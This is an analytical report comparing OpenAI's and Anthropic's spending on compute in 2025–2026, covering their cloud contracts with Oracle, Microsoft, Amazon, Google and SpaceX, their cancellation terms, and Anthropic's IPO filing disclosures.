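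It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. In the third quarter, OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), which draws on reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, only part of which was for compute. Anthropic would have spent more only if compute made up less than half of OpenAI's costs.

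OpenAI's cloud bill was 48% of its $34 billion in costs in 2025. The same share of $21 billion would be about $10 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic spent, but this probably understates OpenAI's bill. Adjusted losses usually leave out some costs, such as employees' share awards, so compute should be a larger share of the $21 billion. A $10 billion quarter would also be below the $12.5 billion average OpenAI needed to reach $50 billion for the year, while its spending was rising.

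The $50 billion plan may be out of date. On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn also depends on revenue and on costs other than compute, so we can't tell from the report how much compute OpenAI bought. But if much of the extra money went on compute, the total for 2026 could be well above $50 billion. OpenAI was probably still ahead in the third quarter, but we would need its compute expense for that quarter to confirm this.

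Even if Anthropic spent as much as OpenAI, it probably got less compute. Rijo reports that about half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, which the company told investors cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts.

Anthropic's spending is likely to rise steeply in 2027. In an amended filing on November 10, it reported that $70.7 billion of its purchase and lease obligations would fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These obligations, most of which are for computing, average almost $18 billion a quarter, compared with the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter. It could spend more if it rents extra compute at short notice, or less if its suppliers deliver late.

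Anthropic's $70.7 billion is larger than OpenAI's $50 billion, but it covers October 2026 to September 2027, a period that starts nine months later than OpenAI's. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and its spending then grows by about 60% a year, it will also spend around $70 billion over Anthropic's 12 months. OpenAI's spending roughly tripled in 2026, so it could easily grow that fast. To compare the two labs properly, we would need to know how much OpenAI owes over the same 12 months.

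Other companies spend much less on rented compute, though some now spend more than Anthropic did in 2025. Google's contract with SpaceX alone costs about $11 billion a year from October 2026. The contracts Meta reportedly signed in 2025 would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity, assuming its Oracle contract lasts six years.

### Signed contracts

Contracts show how much compute a company expects to buy, often over many years. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) tallies these contracts for all buyers as of November 14.

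| Buyer | Signed contracts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion |
| Meta | $65.2 billion |
| All others | about $30 billion |

AIStockWire counts each contract at face value, or at its upper limit if it has one. Its totals therefore combine money that buyers must pay with money they may never spend. A contract with a $50 billion minimum and one with a $50 billion maximum would each add $50 billion.

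Coverage of Anthropic's IPO filing broadly confirms AIStockWire's total. Besides its $110.0 billion minimum with Amazon, Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft and $121.3 billion with Google, Sean reports. A Korean article on the filing, 정 (2026), *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약*, lists three other large items: $161 billion to lease equipment from Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google; up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX; and up to $86 billion for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. Together these contracts total about $644 billion, within 5% of AIStockWire's figure.

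OpenAI has no public filing, so AIStockWire relied on company announcements and suppliers' filings. Of OpenAI's $730.4 billion total, about $300 billion is for Oracle and $250 billion is for Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves $138 billion from OpenAI. CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras account for the other $42.4 billion. These amounts add up to the full total, so AIStockWire appears to have given no value to OpenAI's 2025 contract with Google, and OpenAI's true total may be higher.

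At face value, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is $59 billion, less than half the maximum value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. If either side ended that contract early in 2027, the lead would nearly triple.

Counting only firm contracts would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and none of OpenAI's. But for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, the public documents contain no information about cancellation. Many of these could be just as firm as Anthropic's, and the difference may exist only because Anthropic had to disclose its terms before selling shares to the public. Even under contracts marked non-cancelable, Anthropic can end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

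Other published totals could put either lab first, because they count different things.

| Lab | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | at least $475 billion | future cloud purchases |
| Anthropic | up to $517 billion | deals signed over 11 months |
| Anthropic | up to $750 billion | cloud purchases and chip leases |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | all purchase and lease obligations |
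| OpenAI | $856 billion | long-term plan for compute spending |
| OpenAI | $1.15 trillion | hardware and cloud deals, 2025–2035 |

The $475 billion and $750 billion figures come from Kahn's account of Anthropic's first public filing. Before that filing became public, The Information's reporters added up public statements and earlier reporting to get the $517 billion in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

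Anthropic's $900.9 billion and AIStockWire's $730.4 billion for OpenAI don't show which company has promised more, because the two totals treat leases differently. Anthropic's figure includes an estimated $451.2 billion of payments on leases that had not started by September 30, as well as commitments signed after that date. Some of the leases depend on the landlord getting financing or permits. AIStockWire's total excludes data center leases, which it lists separately to avoid double counting. OpenAI has not published an equivalent figure that includes its leases.

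Less than 8% of the $900.9 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and about half is due after 2030, with some payments as late as 2045. Of the $895.4 billion total that Anthropic had reported a week earlier, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

OpenAI's $856 billion is a plan, so it can include compute that the company has not yet contracted to buy. OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February and raised it in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reached the $1.15 trillion total by adding cloud contracts to deals for hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. That total may count the same compute twice if a cloud company installs some of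 the hardware and rents it to OpenAI.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares OpenAI's plan for 30 GW by 2030 with the 14.8 GW or more that Anthropic had contracted since October 2025. OpenAI's number is a target and Anthropic's is a sum of agreements, so the gap doesn't show how much more compute OpenAI has secured.

The suppliers' backlogs also suggest that the two labs lead all other buyers. In May 2026, contracts involving OpenAI and Anthropic made up around half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, or about $1 trillion, according to reporting quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. Combining AIStockWire's figures with Anthropic's minimums gives about $960 billion for the same four suppliers. The two totals are close partly by chance, because the earlier reporting put Anthropic's planned spending with Google at about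 $200 billion, well above the minimum it later disclosed. The combined share also doesn't show which lab had promised more.

Third place is less certain. All of Oracle's contracts in AIStockWire's tally are with OpenAI, so the tally leaves out the $20 billion contract that Meta reportedly signed with Oracle but has not confirmed. Including it would raise Meta's total to about $85 billion, ahead of Microsoft but still far below Anthropic.

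## How did OpenAI go from one supplier to many?

Until January 2025, Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. By November 2026, OpenAI had also signed contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon, Cerebras, SB Energy and TensorWave. But Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon hold about 94% of the $730.4 billion in signed contracts that AIStockWire counts for OpenAI.

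### Microsoft's exclusive right

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. At the start of 2023, OpenAI still "relied on a single compute provider", its chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

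ChatGPT's growth made relying on one supplier a problem. In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that a lack of processing power had delayed the company's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*.

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was replacing its exclusivity on new capacity for OpenAI with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now use other suppliers, but only after Microsoft had the chance to provide the capacity itself. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a "large" new commitment to Azure, but neither company disclosed its size.

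The change coincided with the launch of Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in 10 GW of AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX backed the project. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft was a technology partner but put in no equity.

Microsoft kept a second exclusive right, over sales, for another 15 months. During that time, OpenAI could offer its application programming interface (API), which businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, only on Azure.

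### CoreWeave, Oracle and Google

OpenAI's first big contract under the new rules was with CoreWeave, which was already renting compute to Microsoft. The contract was worth up to $11.9 billion when the companies announced it in March 2025. They expanded it by up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, bringing the maximum total to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025).

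The agreement with Oracle was more than ten times larger. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity, and OpenAI (2025) later valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. That averages at least $60 billion a year, twice the $30 billion a year that The Wall Street Journal had reported.

The higher figure, $60 billion a year, fits market prices better. If all 4.5 GW were IT power running GB200s, OpenAI would get about 5.4 million H100e and pay $1.27 per H100e-hour. That summer, SemiAnalysis found multi-year prices starting at about $1.30. At $30 billion a year, OpenAI would pay only 63 cents, so the Journal's number may be for a year in which Oracle has delivered only part of the capacity.

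OpenAI counts the Oracle sites as part of Stargate. In September 2025 it announced five new locations, three with Oracle and two with SoftBank. Together with Abilene and some projects with CoreWeave, they brought the planned total to nearly 7 GW. By April 2026 OpenAI had secured more than 10 GW, a goal it had set for 2029, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Much of that capacity did not exist yet, and OpenAI had only about 1.9 GW in use at the end of 2025. Abilene was already running, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there.

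Much less is public about Google. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had a deal with Google Cloud by April 2026, and Epoch AI includes Google among the clouds that supply OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither gives an amount. In an August 2026 blog post, OpenAI's chief financial officer named ten of the company's compute partners but not Google. The contract may be small or may have ended, but the list is incomplete, so Google's absence is weak evidence for either.

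### The end of Microsoft's rights

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services on top of its existing commitments, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute (Microsoft (2025)). Neither company said how many years the purchase covers, so we can't convert it to an annual amount. After the accompanying restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, so it would profit from OpenAI's growth even if other clouds supplied the compute.

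Six days later OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. OpenAI (2025) said it would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, and that AWS aimed to have all the capacity running before the end of 2026. In February 2026 the companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI committed to use about 2 GW of Amazon's own Trainium chips, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it only if certain conditions were met.

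| Date | Supplier | Announced value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–September 2025 | CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | several years |
| July 2025 | Oracle | over $300 billion | five years |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | $250 billion | not disclosed |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $38 billion | seven years |
| February 2026 | Amazon | $100 billion | eight years |

These contracts add up to about $710 billion. The remaining $20 billion in AIStockWire's total is for Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips for answering users' requests quickly.

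The February agreement with Amazon also made AWS the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run teams of AI agents. This was hard to reconcile with Azure's exclusive right to the API. In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but the total now has a cap.

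OpenAI has rented compute from suppliers other than Microsoft since early 2025, at first with Microsoft's consent and since October 2025 without needing it. Ars Technica and others dated the end of the exclusive partnership to April 2026, which is correct for sales but not for renting. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

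### Capacity grew faster than the supplier list

OpenAI has published its year-end power capacity for each year since 2023, along with its annualised revenue. Epoch AI has estimated that capacity in H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power | Compute | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | over $20 billion |

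Over two years OpenAI's power grew 9.5 times and its compute about 17 times, since newer chips do more work per watt. Friar argues that OpenAI's revenue follows its compute, and that the company would have grown faster with more compute. The numbers are consistent with that, and Altman's complaint about delayed products supports it. But the numbers would look much the same if higher sales had let OpenAI rent more compute.

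Microsoft probably supplied most of this growth. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They included $10.6 billion for research and development, about 55% of OpenAI's spending in that category, which also covers researchers' pay. Another $6.0 billion was about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers.

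The $17.2 billion is more than the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on all its cloud compute that year. Some of it may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, but even so, OpenAI is unlikely to have paid other suppliers large amounts. The contracts OpenAI signed in 2025 were mostly for capacity that suppliers would deliver in 2026 or later.

Microsoft's share may since have started to fall. The Next Web reported that, according to accounts The Information reviewed in 2026, about 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to related parties, a group that includes Microsoft. If that figure is for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft received at most about 72%, down from 81% in 2025.

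### From building to leasing, mostly

When OpenAI launched Stargate, it wanted to own some of its data centers, so executives looked for sites in the United States and considered borrowing billions of dollars to develop them. Lenders were unwilling to fund a company losing so much money, Chen wrote in DIGITIMES in February 2026, citing The Information. The joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank had no dedicated team and was not developing any data centers.

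Two months later, OpenAI announced that Stargate had passed 10 GW. The joint venture could still have been dormant, because by then OpenAI was using "Stargate" to mean its whole effort to secure compute, including sites that Oracle and other companies were developing.

Other reports describe the same retreat. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had dropped its plans to build and own data centers and would rent from large cloud companies. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, also reports that OpenAI prefers long-term leases.

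OpenAI dropped or paused some projects. In March 2026 it and Oracle dropped an expansion at Abilene after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). This was probably the 600-megawatt expansion that OpenAI had described as a possibility the previous September. A month later OpenAI paused its Stargate project in the UK, citing regulation and energy costs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

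Although OpenAI has largely retreated from building its own data centers, in July 2026 it announced Project Camellia, a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that it is designing and developing itself. It is contracting with the local utility for 3.2 GW, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). County leaders valued the project at $20 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). That is about $6 billion per gigawatt, less than half of what OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle per gigawatt for a single year, so the figure can hardly include the chips.

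Nine days after announcing Camellia, OpenAI described its policy as "own, partner, or buy", depending on what serves customers and makes economic sense (*Building abundant intelligence*, 2026). So far it has mostly bought capacity from others, and its largest site agreement of 2026 was a lease.

That lease, from August 2026, is for a campus on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The lease covers about 8 GW of IT power, more than four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The 10 GW reported in headlines is the new power supply planned for the site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032 if SB Energy gets the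 permits and financing it needs.

OpenAI (2026) did not say who will own the chips in Ohio. If SB Energy or another company buys them, OpenAI will rent compute. If OpenAI buys them, it will rent only a building with power and own far more chips than it does now. The difference is large, because The Wall Street Journal expects the campus to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

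In a smaller deal in November, TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW for six years at several US sites with no other tenants. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first capacity is due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. The companies did not disclose the price. The deal is part of a partnership for roughly 6 GW of AMD chips that OpenAI and AMD announced in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). TensorWave is the first cloud provider they have named under the partnership, and it accounts for less than 8% of the planned power.

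When OpenAI leases compute, its suppliers have to raise the money instead. In November 2026, Oracle sought to reassure investors that it had raised all the money for its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

### A plan that shrank and grew again

OpenAI's spending plans changed several times in less than a year, and the published figures cover different periods.

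| Date of plan | Compute spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | about $1.4 trillion | eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

The first figure, $1.4 trillion over eight years, appears in a letter to OpenAI from US senator Elizabeth Warren. The average for February assumes that the plan, like July's, began in 2026. If Warren's eight years are right, the annual average fell by only about a third when the total dropped to $600 billion in February, and July's plan brought it almost back to its original level. Commentators often treat the February change as a cut of more than half. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*, for example, describes both totals as spending through 2030.

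These averages are rough because OpenAI expects its spending to rise each year. An eight-year plan would have included several expensive years after 2030, so July's plan may be more ambitious for the years up to 2030 than the original was. The figures may also cover different categories of spending. As Stan points out, OpenAI's February target was for compute, while the figure in the July presentation was for computing power and infrastructure. In late August, Compute Forecast put the plan at about $750 billion without explaining why its figure was lower than July's.

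OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That leaves roughly $800 billion for the next four years, or an average of $200 billion a year. The company plans to pay for this partly with revenue, which it projects will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Even then, it expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in over the five years. If revenue grows more slowly, OpenAI will have to raise more money or rent less compute, and its contracts will determine how much it can cut.

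### What OpenAI gained from more suppliers

OpenAI gained more capacity than Microsoft alone had been providing, and a better chance of getting it on time. When the Abilene expansion fell through in March 2026, OpenAI had other projects to turn to. The next month, it announced that it had added more than 3 GW in 90 days. That figure refers to capacity secured rather than in use, but it suggests that losing one site had not stopped OpenAI's expansion.

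Having several suppliers should also help OpenAI on price. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that "credible choice" lets the company direct its demand to whichever supplier offers the best performance per dollar. She gives no prices to support this, and as chief financial officer she would be unlikely to call OpenAI's contracts expensive.

The public contract values offer a little evidence that Amazon may be a much cheaper source for OpenAI than Oracle. Amazon's $100 billion expansion, which includes about 2 GW of Trainium, averages at most $6.3 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with at least $13 billion for Oracle. But a gigawatt of Trainium may do less computing than a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips, and if Amazon takes years to install the full 2 GW, OpenAI will pay more for each gigawatt it gets.

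Suppliers also offer different chips, so OpenAI can train models on expensive Nvidia systems, use Cerebras where users need fast answers, and serve routine requests on cheaper hardware. In August 2026 it published the first test results for Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed itself. On a public benchmark, Jalapeño handled more work per kilowatt than the commercial systems OpenAI compared it with.

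OpenAI has spread its cloud contracts more widely than its chip purchases. Oracle's Abilene site, Amazon's 2025 contract and the Ohio campus all use Nvidia chips, so a shortage at Nvidia would affect several of OpenAI's suppliers at once.

The suppliers have also brought money and customers. Amazon is investing in OpenAI while selling it compute, and its cloud gives OpenAI another way to reach businesses. In Ohio, Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the construction financing and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. OpenAI could not easily have got all this from Microsoft, which also needed compute for its own products.

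### Why the cancellation terms are mostly unknown

Friar also wrote that OpenAI structures its contracts "with flexibility across providers and hardware types" and commits money in stages as demand appears. This could mean that OpenAI can cancel much of what it has signed, or only that it can switch to newer chips while still owing the full amount.

Public documents don't settle how much of its compute commitments OpenAI could cancel. Its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, worth $688 billion in total, have no published cancellation terms. OpenAI can partly cancel its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras, but these are worth only $42.4 billion. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on announcements for the larger contracts. Microsoft's October 2025 post covers the $250 billion Azure commitment in half a sentence, with no end date, annual minimum or exit clause.

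Under the Ohio lease, OpenAI will start paying rent only as SB Energy completes the capacity. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, including up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its value. The companies evidently thought OpenAI might leave, but we can't tell whether they expected it to use an exit right in the lease or to run out of money.

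The roughly $665 billion of purchase commitments in OpenAI's accounts is little help, because that total may include contracts that OpenAI can cancel.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic did. Anthropic released its filing in October, which made its cancellation terms public. OpenAI had not released its filing by mid-November.

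## How did Anthropic catch up, and what has it promised to pay?

Anthropic's signed commitments for compute grew from about a sixth of the value of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 to 92% by November 2026. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it needs the capacity, but in 2027 it can leave its agreements with SpaceX, which are worth up to $120.5 billion.

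### Most of the catching up happened in 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's total as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill, 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 37% |
| Cloud bill, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 42% |
| Compute in use, end of 2024 | 209,000 H100e | 385,000 H100e | 54% |
| Compute in use, end of 2025 | 1.19 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 68% |
| Signed contracts, end of 2025 | about $105 billion | about $610 billion | 17% |
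| Signed contracts, November 2026 | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion | 92% |

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, while OpenAI's grew four and a half times. But Anthropic's figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI used different methods for the two years. Judging by cloud bills alone, Anthropic barely gained on OpenAI, though the bills understate any capacity that arrived late in the year. Project Rainier's Indiana campus, which had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s in December, could account for nearly half of the increase in Anthropic's compute.

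The growth in Anthropic's contracts is much clearer. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the purchases Anthropic had promised to make, as fixed amounts or minimums, grew from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, leases it had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. At the end of 2025 the two categories totaled about $105 billion, while OpenAI had announced about $610 billion of contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's total comes from announcements and includes some upper limits, but the gap was far too large for that to explain it.

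Anthropic could commit to buying so much compute in 2026 because its sales were growing fast. Its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year, and passed $30 billion by April 2026, according to company announcements collected in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Rijo reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI had about $10 billion that quarter, although Anthropic counts revenue more generously by including the cloud companies' share of some sales.

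Anthropic also needed the compute. It said in its IPO filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs in the past. It typically orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so a wrong forecast takes a long time to correct. In 2026 it signed very large long-term contracts for capacity in later years, and rented more expensive compute at short notice to use in the meantime.

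### What each contract requires

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made the terms public. The company filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. The table shows Anthropic's four largest contracts for cloud capacity as of the first amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
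| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | after a breach, or for any part of the capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

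The contracts with Google and Amazon include what Sean calls a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than it committed to. For example, if Anthropic spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it would owe the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

Microsoft's contract gives Anthropic more protection against late delivery, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. This could matter soon, since the contract started in November 2026 and Microsoft had told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Zinner, working from the October filing, says the contract ends in May 2033, while Sean, working from the amendment, says June.

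Anthropic kept enlarging these contracts while it was preparing to go public. The Microsoft contract began as a $30 billion commitment in November 2025. Parekh, citing a draft of the filing, reports $31 billion for Microsoft and $111 billion for Google. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters' reading of a draft, puts the SpaceX agreements at up to $84.5 billion. The first public filing listed $114.5 billion for Google, and a week later Anthropic raised that to $121.3 billion. Between the drafts and the first amendment, the combined total for Microsoft, Google and SpaceX rose by about $60 billion, while Amazon's total stayed the same.

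The three minimum commitments average about $34 billion a year: $16.5 billion to Google, $11.0 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft. SpaceX would cost about $37 billion a year once it delivers all the capacity. Payments to the three clouds probably start below these averages and rise, so SpaceX is likely to be Anthropic's most expensive supplier by a wide margin in early 2027.

Anthropic's contracts with smaller suppliers depend on whether those companies can build the promised capacity. The contracts with Nscale and Lambda are together worth up to $86 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. The $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic's commitment to AMD also depends on pricing and financing terms.

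### The SpaceX agreements

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent all of Colossus 1. SpaceX's June prospectus described a larger deal, covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity online. That would have come to about $45 billion. After the first three months, either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

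The price was high. If the GPUs outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells, Anthropic was getting about 540,000 H100e and paying a little over $3 per H100e-hour. Multi-year contracts were selling for about half as much in August 2025.

By October the companies had amended the agreements, and the monthly payment was on course to reach about $3.1 billion in December. The number of GPUs at that rate isn't public, so it's unclear whether Anthropic is getting two and a half times as much compute or paying more for each chip. The total of $120.5 billion is an upper limit. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic would not reach it until the second half of 2029 at the full monthly rate. So either the agreements now run longer than they did in June, or the limit is higher than the payments Anthropic is due to make.

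Both sides still have a 90-day exit, but they cannot use it as early. Under the June terms, the agreements could have ended by early November 2026. Now the first can end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. If both ended on those dates, Anthropic would pay SpaceX less than $25 billion from October 2026 onwards, a small part of the headline figure.

SpaceX can also end the agreements. Elon Musk, who runs the company, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX cited this right when explaining to the US Securities and Exchange Commission why it had not published the agreements. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and SpaceX argued that it could not depend on a contract that either side could end so easily. It added that it could quickly find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

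Much of Anthropic's recent short-term compute probably came from SpaceX. In the third quarter, Anthropic's short-term compute cost $5.0 billion, and SpaceX received $5.03 billion from a customer that it did not name but Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Neither company's filing connects the two amounts, but they are so close that they are very likely related.

Anthropic told investors that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, which makes sense given the price and the exit terms. But this could be difficult in the spring of 2027, because SpaceX would by then account for more than 40% of Anthropic's monthly compute bill, judging by the payments due over the year to September. Unless other suppliers deliver quickly or demand weakens, Anthropic will probably need to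 keep most of SpaceX's capacity for longer.

### Why the published totals differ

Reports on the October filing and its amendments give totals from $542 billion to $900.9 billion. Forlini gave the lowest range, adding $417 billion of commitments to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Google will supply some of that capacity and other companies the rest. Anthropic left this uncertain estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

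Anthropic must have added most of the $417 billion in 2026, although Forlini's article dates the figure to December 31, 2025. On that date, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that hadn't yet started came to only about $105 billion. The $417 billion also seems to leave out a large part of what Anthropic had promised, since the same two categories came to $587 billion by June 30, 2026. Global Data Center Hub warns that some measures in the filing overlap, so the true total for June may be lower. After June, Anthropic took on about $245 billion more in minimum obligations.

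Anthropic left its total blank in October, then reported $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment. That figure covers purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30, and almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 31% of the total, and leases that have not yet started make up about half. The leases are the main reason this total is so much larger than Forlini's, even though it appears to exclude the TPU estimate.

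The total probably doesn't include the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX either. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the 12 months after September 30, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of that to longer-term contracts. That leaves about $24 billion for everything else, but ten months of SpaceX capacity at the full rate would cost $31 billion. Anthropic seems to have counted its payments to SpaceX only up to the earliest date it could leave the contract.

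The same measure was $900.9 billion eight days later, in the November 10 amendment, including $5.5 billion of additions. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes.

Parekh's breakdown of the $750 billion total includes up to $150 billion that was still under negotiation, about the same as the upper end of the TPU estimate. The $276.2 billion in cloud minimums is a better guide than any of these totals to what Anthropic owes regardless of how much compute it needs, but it is too low because it leaves out leases and other firm contracts.

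### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic has a newer way of getting compute, which it calls Anthropic Direct. A partner finds a site, arranges power and runs the data center. Anthropic commits to the building early, then leases the chips separately. Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers, is one of the partners. The first facility opened in 2026.

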